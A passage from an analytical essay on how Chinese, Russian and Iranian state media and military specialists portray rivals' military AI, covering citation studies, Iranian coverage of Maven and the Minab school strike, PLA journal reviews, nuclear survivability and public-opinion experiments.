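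*China Daily* cited Russian outlets most often in its articles, 68 times, but it also published the most articles, and Xinhua cited them at a higher rate. *Global Times* cited them 12 times as often on Weibo as on Twitter, while CGTN cited them more often on Twitter. A researcher who looked only at Twitter would have missed how heavily *Global Times* borrowed from Russian outlets for readers in China. Citations on all three platforms rose sharply from early February, before the invasion.

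By contrast, only 18 of the 9,393 images that the seven outlets posted on Weibo had appeared first on a Russian site, as had only 6 of the 7,809 on Twitter. The search covered sites with Russian web addresses and a list of Russian outlets, so it would have missed pictures that first appeared on a messaging app. Even so, this difference is a reason not to rely on one kind of evidence.

Hanley and colleagues also asked whether outlets that cited Russian media more often repeated more Russian disinformation. They counted Weibo posts by 39 Chinese outlets about two stories, that the US funded biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine and that neo-Nazis ran the Ukrainian government. Each extra citation of a Russian outlet was associated with about 1.6% more of these posts, or twice as many for around 42 extra citations. This doesn't prove that citing Russian media led Chinese editors to the stories,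 because editors who already liked them would have gone to Russian media for material. A post that quoted TASS on the laboratories would also have counted as both a citation and a post about the story.

The laboratory story best shows why an outlet's borrowing of a story is weak evidence that its country fears what the story describes. If the laboratories had existed, they would have endangered Russia, which borders Ukraine, far more than China. Yet the topic that Hanley and colleagues' software linked to the laboratories made up 3.2% of the Chinese articles and 1.5% of the Russian ones. The software sorts articles by distinctive words, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable. Chinese outlets ran the story because it suited China's existing argument with Washington about laboratories and the origins of COVID-19.

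The same tests would work for military AI. A researcher could match articles' wording, compare publication times, and record who first published each argument separately from the outlets that repeated it. Sputnik's September article would then count as Chinese. It would also help to know how much Russian outlets borrow from Chinese ones in an ordinary month, since Hanley and colleagues measured only the reverse.

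### What Tasnim granted the enemy

Tasnim, a news agency close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published the most interesting of the Iranian texts near the end of what Press TV calls the 40-day war. The Iraqi agency Shafaq News summarised it in English on 3 April in *US-Israeli AI advantage has not translated into strategic victory against Iran* (2026).

Tasnim made its case in four steps:

1. AI had given the United States and Israel clear tactical superiority. Systems such as Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, let them find more targets, hit them more precisely, and strike sooner after finding them.
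2. None of this had produced strategic success, because AI can't answer the questions that decide a war. It can't tell a government whether an attack will deter an enemy or harden its resolve, or how much pressure it can apply before escalation gets out of hand.
3. Iran had answered such questions well by using "natural intelligence", meaning judgement based on history, knowledge of the region and an understanding of the opponent. Tasnim's examples included Iran's use of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, to apply economic pressure.
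4. Precise data gives commanders an "illusion of control", because they can see the battlefield clearly but not the politics and psychology behind it. Tasnim compared the war with Vietnam and Iraq, where American firepower had not made up for poor strategy.

Tasnim's concession in the first step revealed little that was not already public, so the general rule that an admission of weakness is more informative than abuse needs some care here. Harding's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) reports that on 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, publicly credited AI with cutting work that took hours or days to seconds. A day later, the Pentagon's chief AI officer described Maven at a conference held by Palantir, its maker. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that he explained how the system chose the best-placed unit for a strike and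 suggested munitions and directions of attack. According to Shafaq's summary, Tasnim described Maven only as a platform for processing drone images and electronic signals, which was less than the Pentagon had told the public.

Iranians could also see the bombing for themselves. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports more than 4,000 targets in the first four days. Flatly denying American tactical success would have sounded absurd in Tehran, but few readers could check whether software deserved the credit. Outsiders could not check either. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The outlet also quoted a speaker at a Palantir event as saying that such a system makes an adversary obsolete, a view of the product's tactical value that Tasnim more or less shared.

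The concession also helps Tasnim's argument. The greater the enemy's technical advantage, the more impressive Iran's survival is, and the more credit goes to the leaders who supplied the natural intelligence. Because the admission supports Tasnim's case, it is weak evidence of candour.

A sober account of how well the enemy's targeting worked was still unusual for Iranian state-affiliated media, even if there was little to lose by publishing it. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* describes how these media exaggerated Iran's successes throughout the war, sometimes with fabricated pictures. On 1 March Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln*, and an AI-made video of the ship in flames circulated at the same time. Tasnim itself redistributed, almost in real time, AI-made cartoons mocking Trump and Israel's prime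 minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as Lego figures.

### An Iranian argument with an American label

Tasnim's argument soon appeared on the Greek site Bankingnews, which published *The first AI war in the Middle East* on 4 April. The article makes the same points in much the same order, including those about natural intelligence, the Strait of Hormuz, the illusion of control, and Vietnam and Iraq. It doesn't mention Tasnim, but it does mention a discussion at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank that Tasnim had also cited for the view that AI works badly at the strategic level.

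The next day, Bankingnews ran another article on the contest between human and artificial intelligence in the war, this time presenting the argument as the finding of a Carnegie study. The two outlets may have drawn on a common source, but most likely an Iranian agency's interpretation of the war was misattributed to the American think tank within about two days.

Both articles would be hard to catch with the method that Hanley and colleagues used, because the first has no citation of an Iranian outlet to count and the second appears to cite an American one. A reader can detect the borrowing only by comparing the arguments. A Western analyst who found the Greek article might treat it as independent support for Tasnim, or assume that Tasnim had followed Carnegie.

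### Press TV on Maven, Lavender and Minab

Other Iranian outlets described the same technology quite differently from Tasnim, especially after the heaviest fighting ended. The table compares Tasnim's analysis with some of their stories and an official claim from before the war.

| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Hossein Salami, commander of the Revolutionary Guards | Iran's own AI can strike targets "without harming innocents" |
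| Early April 2026 | Tasnim | AI gave the enemy fast, precise strikes but not strategic success |
| 25 June 2026 | Press TV's *Mission unaccomplished* (2026) | The United States failed to achieve any of its war aims |
| 10 August 2026 | Press TV's *AI failed in enemy’s war against Iran* (2026), reporting a Guards spokesman | The most advanced American technology, including AI, could not overcome Iran's unity and resolve |
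| 2 September 2026 | Press TV's *How US-Israeli war machine used AI and flawed intelligence* (2026) | AI targeting relied on old intelligence and too little human oversight, and contributed to attacks on schools and hospitals |

The same channel ran the August and September stories about three weeks apart. AI had failed in the first story, but in the second it had contributed to the deaths of many civilians. Both accounts can be true, since a weapon can kill people without winning a war, but they served different purposes. The spokesman was praising Iranians, while the September article was accusing Americans and Israelis.

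The September article was meant at least partly for foreigners. Six days later HispanTV, the Spanish-language channel of the state broadcaster that also runs Press TV, published a version by Ivan Kesic, *¿Cómo EEUU e Israel utilizaron IA e inteligencia defectuosa contra infraestructuras civiles?* (2026). Kesic wrote that American Tomahawk missiles had hit the Minab school and a sports hall in Lamerd, killing nearly 200 civilians, most of them children. Kesic blamed AI that used obsolete information without proper human supervision, and called the result an industrialised mechanism of civilian death.

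Much of this is accurate. Airwars (2026), an organisation that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 dead at the Minab school and a neighbouring pharmacy. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) gives Iran's figure as at least 168 and reports that the Trump administration at first blamed Iran without offering evidence. By June the United States had not formally admitted harming civilians there, although it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Guards base.

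The coverage is weakest on the part AI played. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a report by the German technology site heise online, points to outdated data and the whole chain of decisions behind the strike, and says that a chatbot such as Claude apparently was not decisive in choosing the target. Press TV's emphasis on old intelligence fits those findings better than CCTV's headline does, but Kesic's phrase "industrialised mechanism" goes beyond them.

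Press TV's summary emphasises negligence rather than deliberate murder. A murder charge would have been more damaging, and Tasnim's praise for American precision would have helped it, because a precise force that hits a school seems to have done so deliberately. But negligence was easier to support with Western reporting, and foreign readers were more likely to believe it.

Press TV filed its article under "Lavender" as well as Maven. Lavender is an Israeli system that flags people as suspected militants, and a related system, Gospel, recommends buildings to bomb. The Israeli magazine +972 brought both to wide attention through its reporting on Gaza in 2023 and 2024. Naming Lavender in a story about Iran links the Iranian dead to the Palestinian dead, which is useful for winning sympathy abroad but less informative about what threatens Iran's leaders.

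Iranian officials are probably more worried about a different Israeli system. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about a new, classified AI platform that searches many data streams for clues to Iranian leaders' lives and movements. Some of the data apparently came from equipment installed to cut Iranians off from outside communication. Iranian outlets have good reason to avoid the subject, because covering it would mean admitting that the state's tools for controlling the public had helped expose its leaders. If officials do fear this platform more than Lavender, a count of articles would wrongly suggest the reverse.

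### Why would an outlet at war praise the enemy's weapons?

Iranian outlets may credit enemy AI to excuse Iran's losses. The Guards, whose job includes protecting the country's leaders, had failed to protect Ali Khamenei, and losing to the first army that fought with AI on a large scale is less embarrassing than losing to one with better spies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of Israeli methods includes bombs planted months in advance, which requires people on the ground. If the coverage is meant as an excuse, it should credit software for killings that depended on informers or on gaps in Iran's air defences. This explanation would be much weaker if Tasnim criticised the Guards' own security in the same weeks.

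Tasnim may also have meant its analysis as a warning. The passage on the illusion of control reads like advice to American commanders not to escalate because they mistake a clear picture for a winning position. A serious warning to Washington would probably include a consequence, and officials would repeat it. Iran did threaten American AI companies' offices and staff that spring, but Shafaq's summary of the Tasnim analysis contains no threat. A warning to Iranian officers would include ways to hide from Maven, such as moving more often or using decoys, whereas Tasnim's general remarks about strategy would be of little use to a missile crew.

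The references to Carnegie, Vietnam and Iraq suggest an appeal to foreign opinion, particularly to Americans who already doubted the war. But a writer seeking foreign sympathy would probably have said more about dead children, as Press TV and HispanTV later did. Comparing Tasnim's Persian and English services would help identify the intended audience. If the concession appeared prominently in Persian, Tasnim wanted Iranians to read it. If it appeared only in English or Arabic, it was probably not meant as an excuse, because the people who suffered the losses would not have seen it.

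Finally, Tasnim's writer may have believed the analysis. Several Westerners have since reached similar conclusions. In July, *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) said that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace despite the combined strength of its enemies. In August, *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argued that strategic air power had failed again, even with AI's help. In November, Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Feldstein works at Carnegie, the institution Tasnim had cited in April, so his agreement with Tasnim is less independent than it looks.

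These later judgements make Tasnim's conclusion more credible, but they do not show that Tasnim was being candid. The war was only five weeks old when Tasnim's writer predicted its outcome, and a writer privately convinced that Iran was losing would have had every reason to make the same prediction.

The motives can also coexist, as Chubb and Wang found with China's campaign over the South China Sea. A Guards officer could sincerely believe that AI had won the Americans every battle but no war, and also welcome an excuse. Making an excuse and giving an honest assessment seem the most plausible of the four motives, though the evidence does not show which mattered more.

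Iran's later purchases would help show what the Guards concluded about AI's role in the war. Recorded Future traces Iran's national AI strategy to an order Khamenei gave in 2021. It notes that sanctions have held the strategy back and that nobody outside Iran has confirmed the country's use of AI on the battlefield. Iran International's *Iran using AI for precise missile strikes, says IRGC chief* reports that Salami was boasting of AI-guided missiles a year before the war, so the Guards did not always think natural intelligence was enough. If they now spend scarce money on their own targeting software, they took the tactical half of Tasnim's analysis more seriously than the strategic half. If they spend it on decoys, deeper tunnels and catching informers, they may have concluded that AI was only part of what went wrong.

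## Public stories compared with professional military writing

If stories about a rival's weapons reflect real fear, officers should voice the same worries when they write for one another. Armed forces don't release their internal papers on AI, so researchers study the journals where officers, defence engineers and academics publish. Most of this research is about China.

### Counting the United States in Chinese journals

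For *The US factor in Chinese perceptions of militarized AI*, Zeng searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. The search found 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Most of their authors worked for military institutes, universities or companies.

Of the 140 articles, 90 mention the United States. Zeng used software to count country names across all the texts, and the United States came up more often than all other countries combined.

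The earliest article, from 1988, discussed American use of decision-support systems and argued that China should study them with some urgency. Chinese authors then showed little interest in military AI until 2015. Articles multiplied after the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology, and after AlphaGo's success at Go. The most cited of the 140 articles explains how AlphaGo works and how an army might use the same methods. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, wrote elsewhere that an army can catch up in machinery by updating its equipment. But Hu warned that if China fell behind in AI, "we may never catch up", because a war might not allow the time.

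Zeng found anxiety and admiration in these articles. A writer who believes the Americans are ahead has reason both to fear them and to copy them. The writers study American strategies, research programmes and even vocabulary for lessons. They mostly want China to narrow the gap, and say less about overtaking the United States. Some thought China was also behind Israel and Russia in putting military AI to practical use.

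Chinese public coverage in 2026 was very different in tone from the military journals. Jiang Bin of the defence ministry warned of a *Terminator* future, and Huanqiu's expert said that China's progress had made Americans anxious. In the journals, it was Chinese authors who were anxious, and PLA officers had been treating the American military as a model, which few Huanqiu readers would guess.

Some of that contrast may be due to timing. Zeng's articles end in 2022, before the Chinese models that Huanqiu praised came out, so Chinese specialists may have become more confident since then.

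Zeng's counts also measure attention rather than fear. Zeng bases the finding of anxiety on reading and quoting articles, and gives no figure for how many express it. The search would have missed an article about Maven or a particular American drone if its title lacked either of the two words, and one would expect such articles to express the most specific fears.

### What Chinese experts doubt

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 articles on military AI from the same database, all from 2020 to 2022. Fifty-nine discussed obstacles that China faced, of which PLA authors wrote 20 and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the authors believed the United States was ahead in the military use of AI.

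Chinese military writers complained that China has little combat data for training AI because it has not fought a war for more than four decades, and that its exercises are too mild to make up for the shortage. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. Others described Chinese sensors as well below the best foreign ones. Many distrusted AI because nobody can fully explain how a neural network reaches its recommendation, and they worried that it might kill civilians or their own troops.

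Zeng, by contrast, found that caution was rare. One exception was an article by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Zeng's and Bresnick's findings conflict less than they seem to, because the writers Bresnick studied generally seem to have wanted the PLA to have better AI soon, even as they criticized today's AI.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, extends the coverage to July 2025. It draws on news reports, commentary and 16 journals in which PLA researchers publish. The main subject was the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Authors in these sources still complained about scarce data and about commanders who did not understand AI. They also worried about hallucinations (false statements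 that a model presents as fact), hidden back doors in software, and "information cocoons", in which officers see only what an algorithm has selected for them.

Most of these fears concern China's own AI, so they are not direct evidence that Chinese officers fear American AI. But PLA engineers have reason to believe Chinese media's claim that American targeting software is unreliable, because they report similar faults in the technology they work with.

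The two reviews disagree about escalation. Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought that AI and related technologies could make pre-emptive strikes and arms races more likely. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation in the PLA publications they read. The choice of journals probably explains much of the difference. RAND's list includes technical journals such as *Acta Armamentarii*, *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, which are unlikely to publish essays on crisis stability. Bresnick's search also picked up policy articles by civilian scholars. Wang and colleagues add that PLA researchers may not appreciate the risk, or may discuss it only in classified or internal journals. The lack of discussion in the publications they read is therefore poor evidence that the PLA is complacent.

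The doubts Bresnick collected may be out of date, since the latest are from 2022. By March 2026, Bresnick and two colleagues were emphasising Chinese progress. According to the subtitle of their *Foreign Affairs* article, *China's AI Arsenal* (CSET, 2026), the PLA's technology strategy is working.

### Could China's nuclear forces survive?

Chinese specialists come closest to describing a fear of American AI when they write about nuclear weapons. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on having enough missiles to retaliate after an enemy attack. Mobile launchers and submarines survive by hiding, and AI that searches large amounts of satellite and sensor data might find them.

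Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University that sets out the argument. Its authors, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, reasoned in steps:

1. AI would not have to find every launcher. It could undermine deterrence just by making retaliation less certain.
2. Leaders who doubted that their missiles would survive would feel more pressure to strike first.
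3. They might instead build more dangerous weapons to restore the balance, and the resulting arms race could push countries into fielding unsafe AI.
4. A country on the defensive could attack the enemy's sensors, fool its algorithms or hide its forces better, but these steps could also alarm the other side and lead to accidental escalation.

This fits the threat-perception reading much better than a general complaint about American recklessness would, because it describes a particular danger to China and proposes countermeasures. But Chen and Zhu were also hopeful that stronger missile silos could preserve the ability to retaliate, and that better reconnaissance might give distrustful governments more reliable information about each other.

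Chinese specialists disagree about how serious the danger is. Richter, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, cites some who doubt that drones with conventional explosives could destroy reinforced silos, or that underwater drones could search enough ocean to find submarines. Others take the underwater threat more seriously, partly because China has only six missile submarines to America's 14. Analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology worried about cyberattacks that could paralyse nuclear systems too quickly for anyone to identify the attacker.

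Another Jamestown Foundation article cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI. Unlike American military analysts, the Chinese writers were mainly concerned with false negatives, meaning real attacks that a warning system misses. One would expect this concern from a country that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack.

Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, finds continuing fear in China that American AI could help locate launch sites on land and at sea, and improve the missile defences that any surviving Chinese missiles would have to penetrate. But Yuan also reports general confidence that the nuclear balance can hold, because governments can harden, hide and duplicate their forces and have so far used AI in nuclear systems only tentatively. Chinese analysts put little trust in AI and want people to stay in charge. Yuan's sourcing is uneven. For example,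 the footnote to a claim that American military AI would speed up an arms race contains only the words "Chinese sources here".

Ordinary Chinese readers have been told at least a little about this fear. In July 2021 *PLA Daily* warned that drone swarms could get through layered air defences and threaten China's ability to retaliate, giving an enemy "unilaterally assured destruction". The Chinese stories about Maven in 2026 focused more on civilian deaths and American hegemony. An analyst who relied on them would miss what may be the specialists' gravest worry. Beijing has good reason not to publicise that worry, because a deterrent is less effective if its owner says it might not survive.

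Saalman notes that Chinese academic work on this subject draws on Western writing. American scholars have published similar arguments about AI and hidden missiles, so a Chinese article that repeats them may partly reflect its author's reading. The *PLA Daily* article and the Tsinghua report could both draw partly on the same American papers.

### What the PLA tries to buy

Researchers can check what specialists write against procurement notices. The notices that Probasco and colleagues studied include more than 9,000 related to AI. Many were for technology to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. Others were for decision-support systems, which the PLA hopes will make up for weaknesses among its officers. One described a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines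 of a few months, which suggests they were experiments rather than finished weapons.

The notices are consistent with the journals, which describe a military that measures itself against the American one. But the notices mostly show concern about American ships and satellites, with AI as part of the response. A request for ways to fool Maven would be better evidence that the PLA fears American AI.

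Some notices were for software that would read news and social media and predict unrest or political tension. A foreign newspaper story could therefore become one input to a forecast that Chinese commanders receive. The KGB's scientists similarly hoped to feed many kinds of intelligence into RYAN.

Outsiders can't easily check these findings. The notices are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual documents because they are sensitive. CSET did not count notices by purpose, since many were vague or had several purposes, so its account of the PLA's priorities depends on the researchers' judgement.

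### Which themes match

The table compares the professional writing with the Chinese public texts. "Only" means that a theme appeared in just one of the two groups in the texts and studies described here. A wider search might find exceptions.

| Theme | Where it appears | Public example | Professional example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI makes dangerous mistakes | Both | CCTV on the Minab school | Engineers on hallucinations and unexplained recommendations |
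| AI makes American intervention easier | Both | Jiang Bin on violations of sovereignty | Defence university authors on a "hegemonic country" |
| Power and computer networks are vulnerable | Both | Mao Ning on American hacking of power grids | Army engineers on attacks against power plants and computing centres |
| American AI threatens China's nuclear forces | Both, but mainly professional | *PLA Daily* in 2021 | Chen and Zhu's report |
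| Americans are hypocrites about AI | Public only | *China Daily* and Huanqiu | None |
| Americans are afraid of losing to China | Public only | Huanqiu | None |
| The PLA should learn from American practice | Professional only | None | Many of Zeng's 140 articles |
| China lacks combat data and good sensors | Professional only | None | Bresnick's 59 articles |

The shared themes somewhat support the threat-perception reading, but the matches are loose. For example, Mao and the army engineers both saw power supplies as a weak point. But Mao was describing American hackers who use AI, while the engineers feared any attack on the electricity and computers that the PLA's own AI needs.

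In an article that Wang and colleagues quote, Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology argued that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. Their argument and some of their vocabulary resemble Jiang's. Professional authors also use the Party's slogans, so the shared language may show only that both groups know the official line.

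The two themes found only in public stories fit the mobilization reading, because they flatter Chinese readers and contain nothing an engineer could use. The themes found only in professional writing are embarrassing, and Wang and colleagues suggest that news media may leave out weaknesses the Party finds inconvenient. Before the military parade of September 2025, *People's Daily* and other state media stressed in their headlines how "intelligentized" the weapons on show were. In PLA publications from the preceding months, Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to make several machines work together, and no evidence that anyone had put it into practice.

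*PLA Daily* has features of both the public and professional groups. Officers read it for professional reasons, but the Party controls it and news agencies reprint its articles. During RAND's review period, it ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains and also warned officers about hallucinations. Moving it from the public group to the professional one would leave almost no public discussion of the nuclear threat in the table.

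For a stricter comparison, a researcher could choose one American system, such as Maven, collect public and professional Chinese texts about it from the same few months, and have coders who don't know where each text appeared record the danger it describes. Texts by officers who wrote about the system in both a journal and a newspaper would be better still. If the same officer expressed worry in the journal and scorn in the newspaper, a difference in authors could not explain the contrast.

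### How far to trust the journals

Foreigners can read these journals, so the comparison is between two kinds of public writing. Large-scale deception still seems unlikely, because it would also mislead the Chinese engineers who rely on the journals. Bresnick makes a similar point about articles that specialists write for each other.

A greater problem is that an engineer who says the United States is ahead is also making a case for more research funding. Wang Li, who wrote in one of Zeng's articles that China "urgently needs to catch up", worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. The author Bresnick cites on China's poor sensors was vice chairman of a sensor industry association, and recommended that the government fund companies developing sensor materials. The Soviet defence industry used the Strategic Defense Initiative in the same way to promote projects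 it already wanted.

Claims deserve more weight when they go against the author's own interests. Li and Du urged a military readership to be careful about AI when nearly everyone else was calling for more of it, and they had no obvious funding to gain. A missile engineer who wrote that China's launchers were safe from American AI would be more convincing than one who wanted money for new launchers.

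Censorship affects both kinds of text. Bresnick warns that authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove whole articles. To allow for this, Bresnick treated recommendations as signs of weakness, so an author who urged China to develop better sensors counted as saying that its sensors were inadequate. This method is sensible when open criticism can damage a career, but it can mistake promotion of a technology for an admission of weakness. Saying that China is behind is also not dissent, because Xi Jinping has told the PLA to speed up, and the PLA's aim of matching the American military by mid-century implies that it has not done so yet.

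In the earlier example with invented figures, hostile news coverage barely moved the estimated probability that Beijing was alarmed, while an internal study raised it from 50% to 86%. Journal articles are probably stronger evidence than news coverage but weaker than an internal study. Suppose articles expressing worry about a particular American system appear 80% of the time when the leadership is alarmed, and 40% of the time when it isn't, because engineers still want funding. Finding such articles would raise the estimate from 50% to about 67%.

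Even sincere specialists may not speak for their leaders. Bresnick makes no claim about how much influence these authors have, and many of them lack access to secret programmes. Their articles are most useful as evidence of which dangers a Chinese leader might hear about from an adviser.

### Russian specialists

Researchers know less about how Russian specialists' views compare with Russian public coverage. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, published in 2021 by the American research organisation CNA, described military thinkers who hoped that AI would help Russia gain an information advantage on the battlefield. Because the study predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it is now mainly useful as history. Puranen and Kukkola (2025) compared Chinese and Russian academic debates about how AI will affect warfare, but that comparison does not show whether Russian newspaper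 coverage matches the views of Russian officers.

There is better evidence of a gap between Russian boasts and Russian abilities. Sokolov writes in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that Russian-made AI is years behind the West's despite the Kremlin's triumphant rhetoric, and that Russia's supposed "AI sovereignty" depends on smuggled Western chips. In November 2025 Vladimir Putin announced a new headquarters to speed up development. The contrast resembles the one in China between confident headlines and worried engineers, but the Russian evidence comes from hardware and policy rather than from specialists admitting weakness to one another.

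Russia has the combat data that Chinese authors say China lacks. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a Russian military effort, begun in 2025, to collect drone video, operators' control data and strike results. The military links each record to an individual pilot and uses the collection to train AI.

Russian officers can therefore judge AI partly from their own experience of combat, and may depend less than Chinese authors on foreign publications. Their views would most likely appear in *Military Thought*, the defence ministry's theoretical journal. If the journal discusses losses to Western-supplied AI that TASS and RT leave out, Russian media would resemble Chinese media in hiding the specialists' main worries. Nobody seems to have made that comparison for Russia, or a similar one for Iran.

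## Experiments on how audiences respond

Under the mobilization reading, officials intend stories about a rival's weapons to win support at home. Close reading cannot show whether the stories succeed, so researchers run experiments. They randomly assign who sees a message, then compare the opinions of people who saw it with those of people who didn't. Most of the relevant work comes from China, and very little of it concerns AI.

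These experiments measure how a message affects its audience, not why an editor published it. If a message wins support, the editor could have published it for that reason, but may also have believed all of it.

### Tough talk in China

Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, studied how Chinese citizens judge their government in territorial and maritime disputes. One experiment described a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded only some respondents of recent events. According to Weiss (2016), in *Here’s what China’s people really think about the South China Sea*, they ran both experiments nationally among internet users between October 2015 and March 2016, so the results may not hold for older and rural people.

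Respondents penalised inaction after an explicit threat of force, as the theory of audience costs predicts. Li and Chen (2018) found a similar penalty in experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, who disapproved of empty threats because they feared damage to China's international reputation.

But Weiss and Dafoe also found that respondents approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that turn out to be empty. The table adds results from their related work.

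| What respondents read | Effect on approval of the government |
|---|---|
| An explicit threat of force, followed by inaction | Lower |
| Vague tough talk, followed by inaction | Higher |
| Restraint now, justified by success later | Higher |
| A reminder of China's "national humiliation" by foreign powers between the 1840s and 1940s | Higher |
| A reminder of recent American provocations | Lower |

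The last two rows seem to conflict, since both reminders concern injuries by foreigners. A likely explanation is that nobody expects today's government to respond to the Opium Wars. The recent provocations included American B-52 bombers flying through China's air zone in the East China Sea, and a reader reminded of those flights may well ask why the government allowed them. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) concluded that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough, even when the provocation is exaggerated or hypothetical.

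Two real events supported this. American warships sailed through disputed parts of the South China Sea on 27 October 2015 and 30 January 2016, while the surveys were under way, and Weiss reports that approval of the government dipped after each patrol. Respondents were not randomly assigned to answer before or after the patrols, so other news may have contributed. Chinese state media also denounced the patrols, so it is unclear whether people were reacting to the ships or to the coverage.

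None of the respondents read about AI, but if the pattern carries over, some Chinese stories about American military AI are riskier to publish than others. A story about American hegemony repeats an old grievance without putting pressure on the government to act. When Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said that American hackers were already inside Chinese networks, readers could reasonably ask what Beijing was doing about it. Mao's promise of "all measures necessary" was vague enough to count as bluster, which on this evidence would please people at home without committing the government to anything.

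### Why popular bluster is a weak signal

In the earlier example, bluffing benefited a leader only if the likely prize outweighed the audience cost. Now suppose vague tough talk earns the leader approval worth *b* even when the rival ignores it. If the rival gives way with probability *p* and the prize is worth *v*, the leader gains *p* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × *b* on average, which is positive for any *p*. Leaders will therefore talk tough whether or not they intend to fight, so foreigners cannot infer their intentions from the talk.

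There is some evidence against this theory. In *Forecasting the use of force*, Wong (2026) tested whether vague threats against Taiwan in *People's Daily* came before Chinese military action. Wong used software trained on the newspaper's foreign coverage since 1949 to list terms that appear in similar contexts to "consequence" and two related phrases. Wong and two assistants chose 19 listed phrases that imply punishment without naming an action or a date. Wong calculated what percentage of the words in each of 1,111 articles about Taiwan from 2016 to 2022 belonged to those phrases. The dates on which China used force against Taiwan came from a database that classifies events from news reports.

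When the average score was one percentage point higher, the odds of an incident the next day were 2.7 times as high. If the chance of an incident on an ordinary day were 2%, it would rise to about 5%. The result held when Wong allowed for differences between years and for incidents on the previous day.

An increase of one percentage point is large, because the most threatening of the 1,111 articles scored only 2.06. China did not attack Taiwan in those years, so the incidents must have been something much smaller, such as military flights, or reports that the database misclassified. Wong scored days without an article as zero, and at least 1,446 of the 2,557 days had none. The result may therefore partly reflect that *People's Daily* writes about Taiwan when relations are tense.

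Even so, the finding is a useful corrective, because tough talk that is popular and carries little risk can still become more common before a government acts, perhaps because officials want to prepare the public. The result is less informative about stories on American targeting software, which mostly contain no threats that Wong's 19 phrases would detect.

### Stirring the public up and calming it down

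Frances Yaping Wang's theory links Chinese media campaigns to gaps between public opinion and policy. Wang calls a campaign that stirs up a moderate public a "mobilization campaign" and one that calms a hawkish public a "pacification campaign", according to Columbia University's *The Art of State Persuasion*. Wang has tested the theory on 21 Chinese diplomatic crises, and the South China Sea arbitration of 2016 is the main example of a pacification campaign.

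Beijing expected to lose a territorial arbitration, but much of the public did not. In Weiss and Dafoe's surveys, about 60% of respondents expected a ruling wholly or partly in China's favor, and only 20% expected a total or partial loss. An adverse ruling could therefore have caused public anger, some of it at the government.

Before the ruling, Chinese officials and state media repeatedly denied that the tribunal had any authority. Weiss suggests this may have been meant to lessen the ruling's impact. On 12 July the tribunal found for the Philippines, and the Chinese government declared the ruling "null and void". State media told readers on WeChat that the best response was to ignore it, while promising to meet "any provocation whatsoever" by the United States and its allies. Censors worked to rein in online calls for war. Police were reportedly stationed outside the Philippine embassy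 in Beijing, and no protests took place there that week.

A foreign analyst who read only the promise about provocations would have expected a confrontation. The actions of the censors and the police are better evidence of the government's intentions, because a government preparing its people to fight has little reason to silence those who want to. But Chubb and Wang also found signs of mobilization in the same campaign, so no single label fully describes it.

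Leaders can also make restraint acceptable by means other than bluster. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict with Japan and found that leaders might calm the public by threatening economic sanctions, invoking China's peaceful identity or accepting United Nations mediation. Jiang Bin of the defence ministry was most obviously addressing foreigners when he said that the United Nations should take the lead on military AI, but such language may also appeal to the Chinese public.

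Applying Wang's theory to AI requires knowing what the Chinese public thinks of American military AI and how that compares with policy. Nobody seems to have published a survey of those opinions. If most people rarely think about the Pentagon's Project Maven, there is little anger to calm, and a loud campaign about it would more likely be an attempt to stir them up.

### Crude propaganda and softer kinds

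In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), Haifeng Huang argued that heavy-handed propaganda can deter opposition without persuading anyone. A government that fills every classroom and channel with one message shows it has the money and control to do so, and citizens conclude that opposing it would be futile. Huang surveyed Chinese college students and found that those with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they thought the state was better at keeping order and were less willing to take part in dissent.

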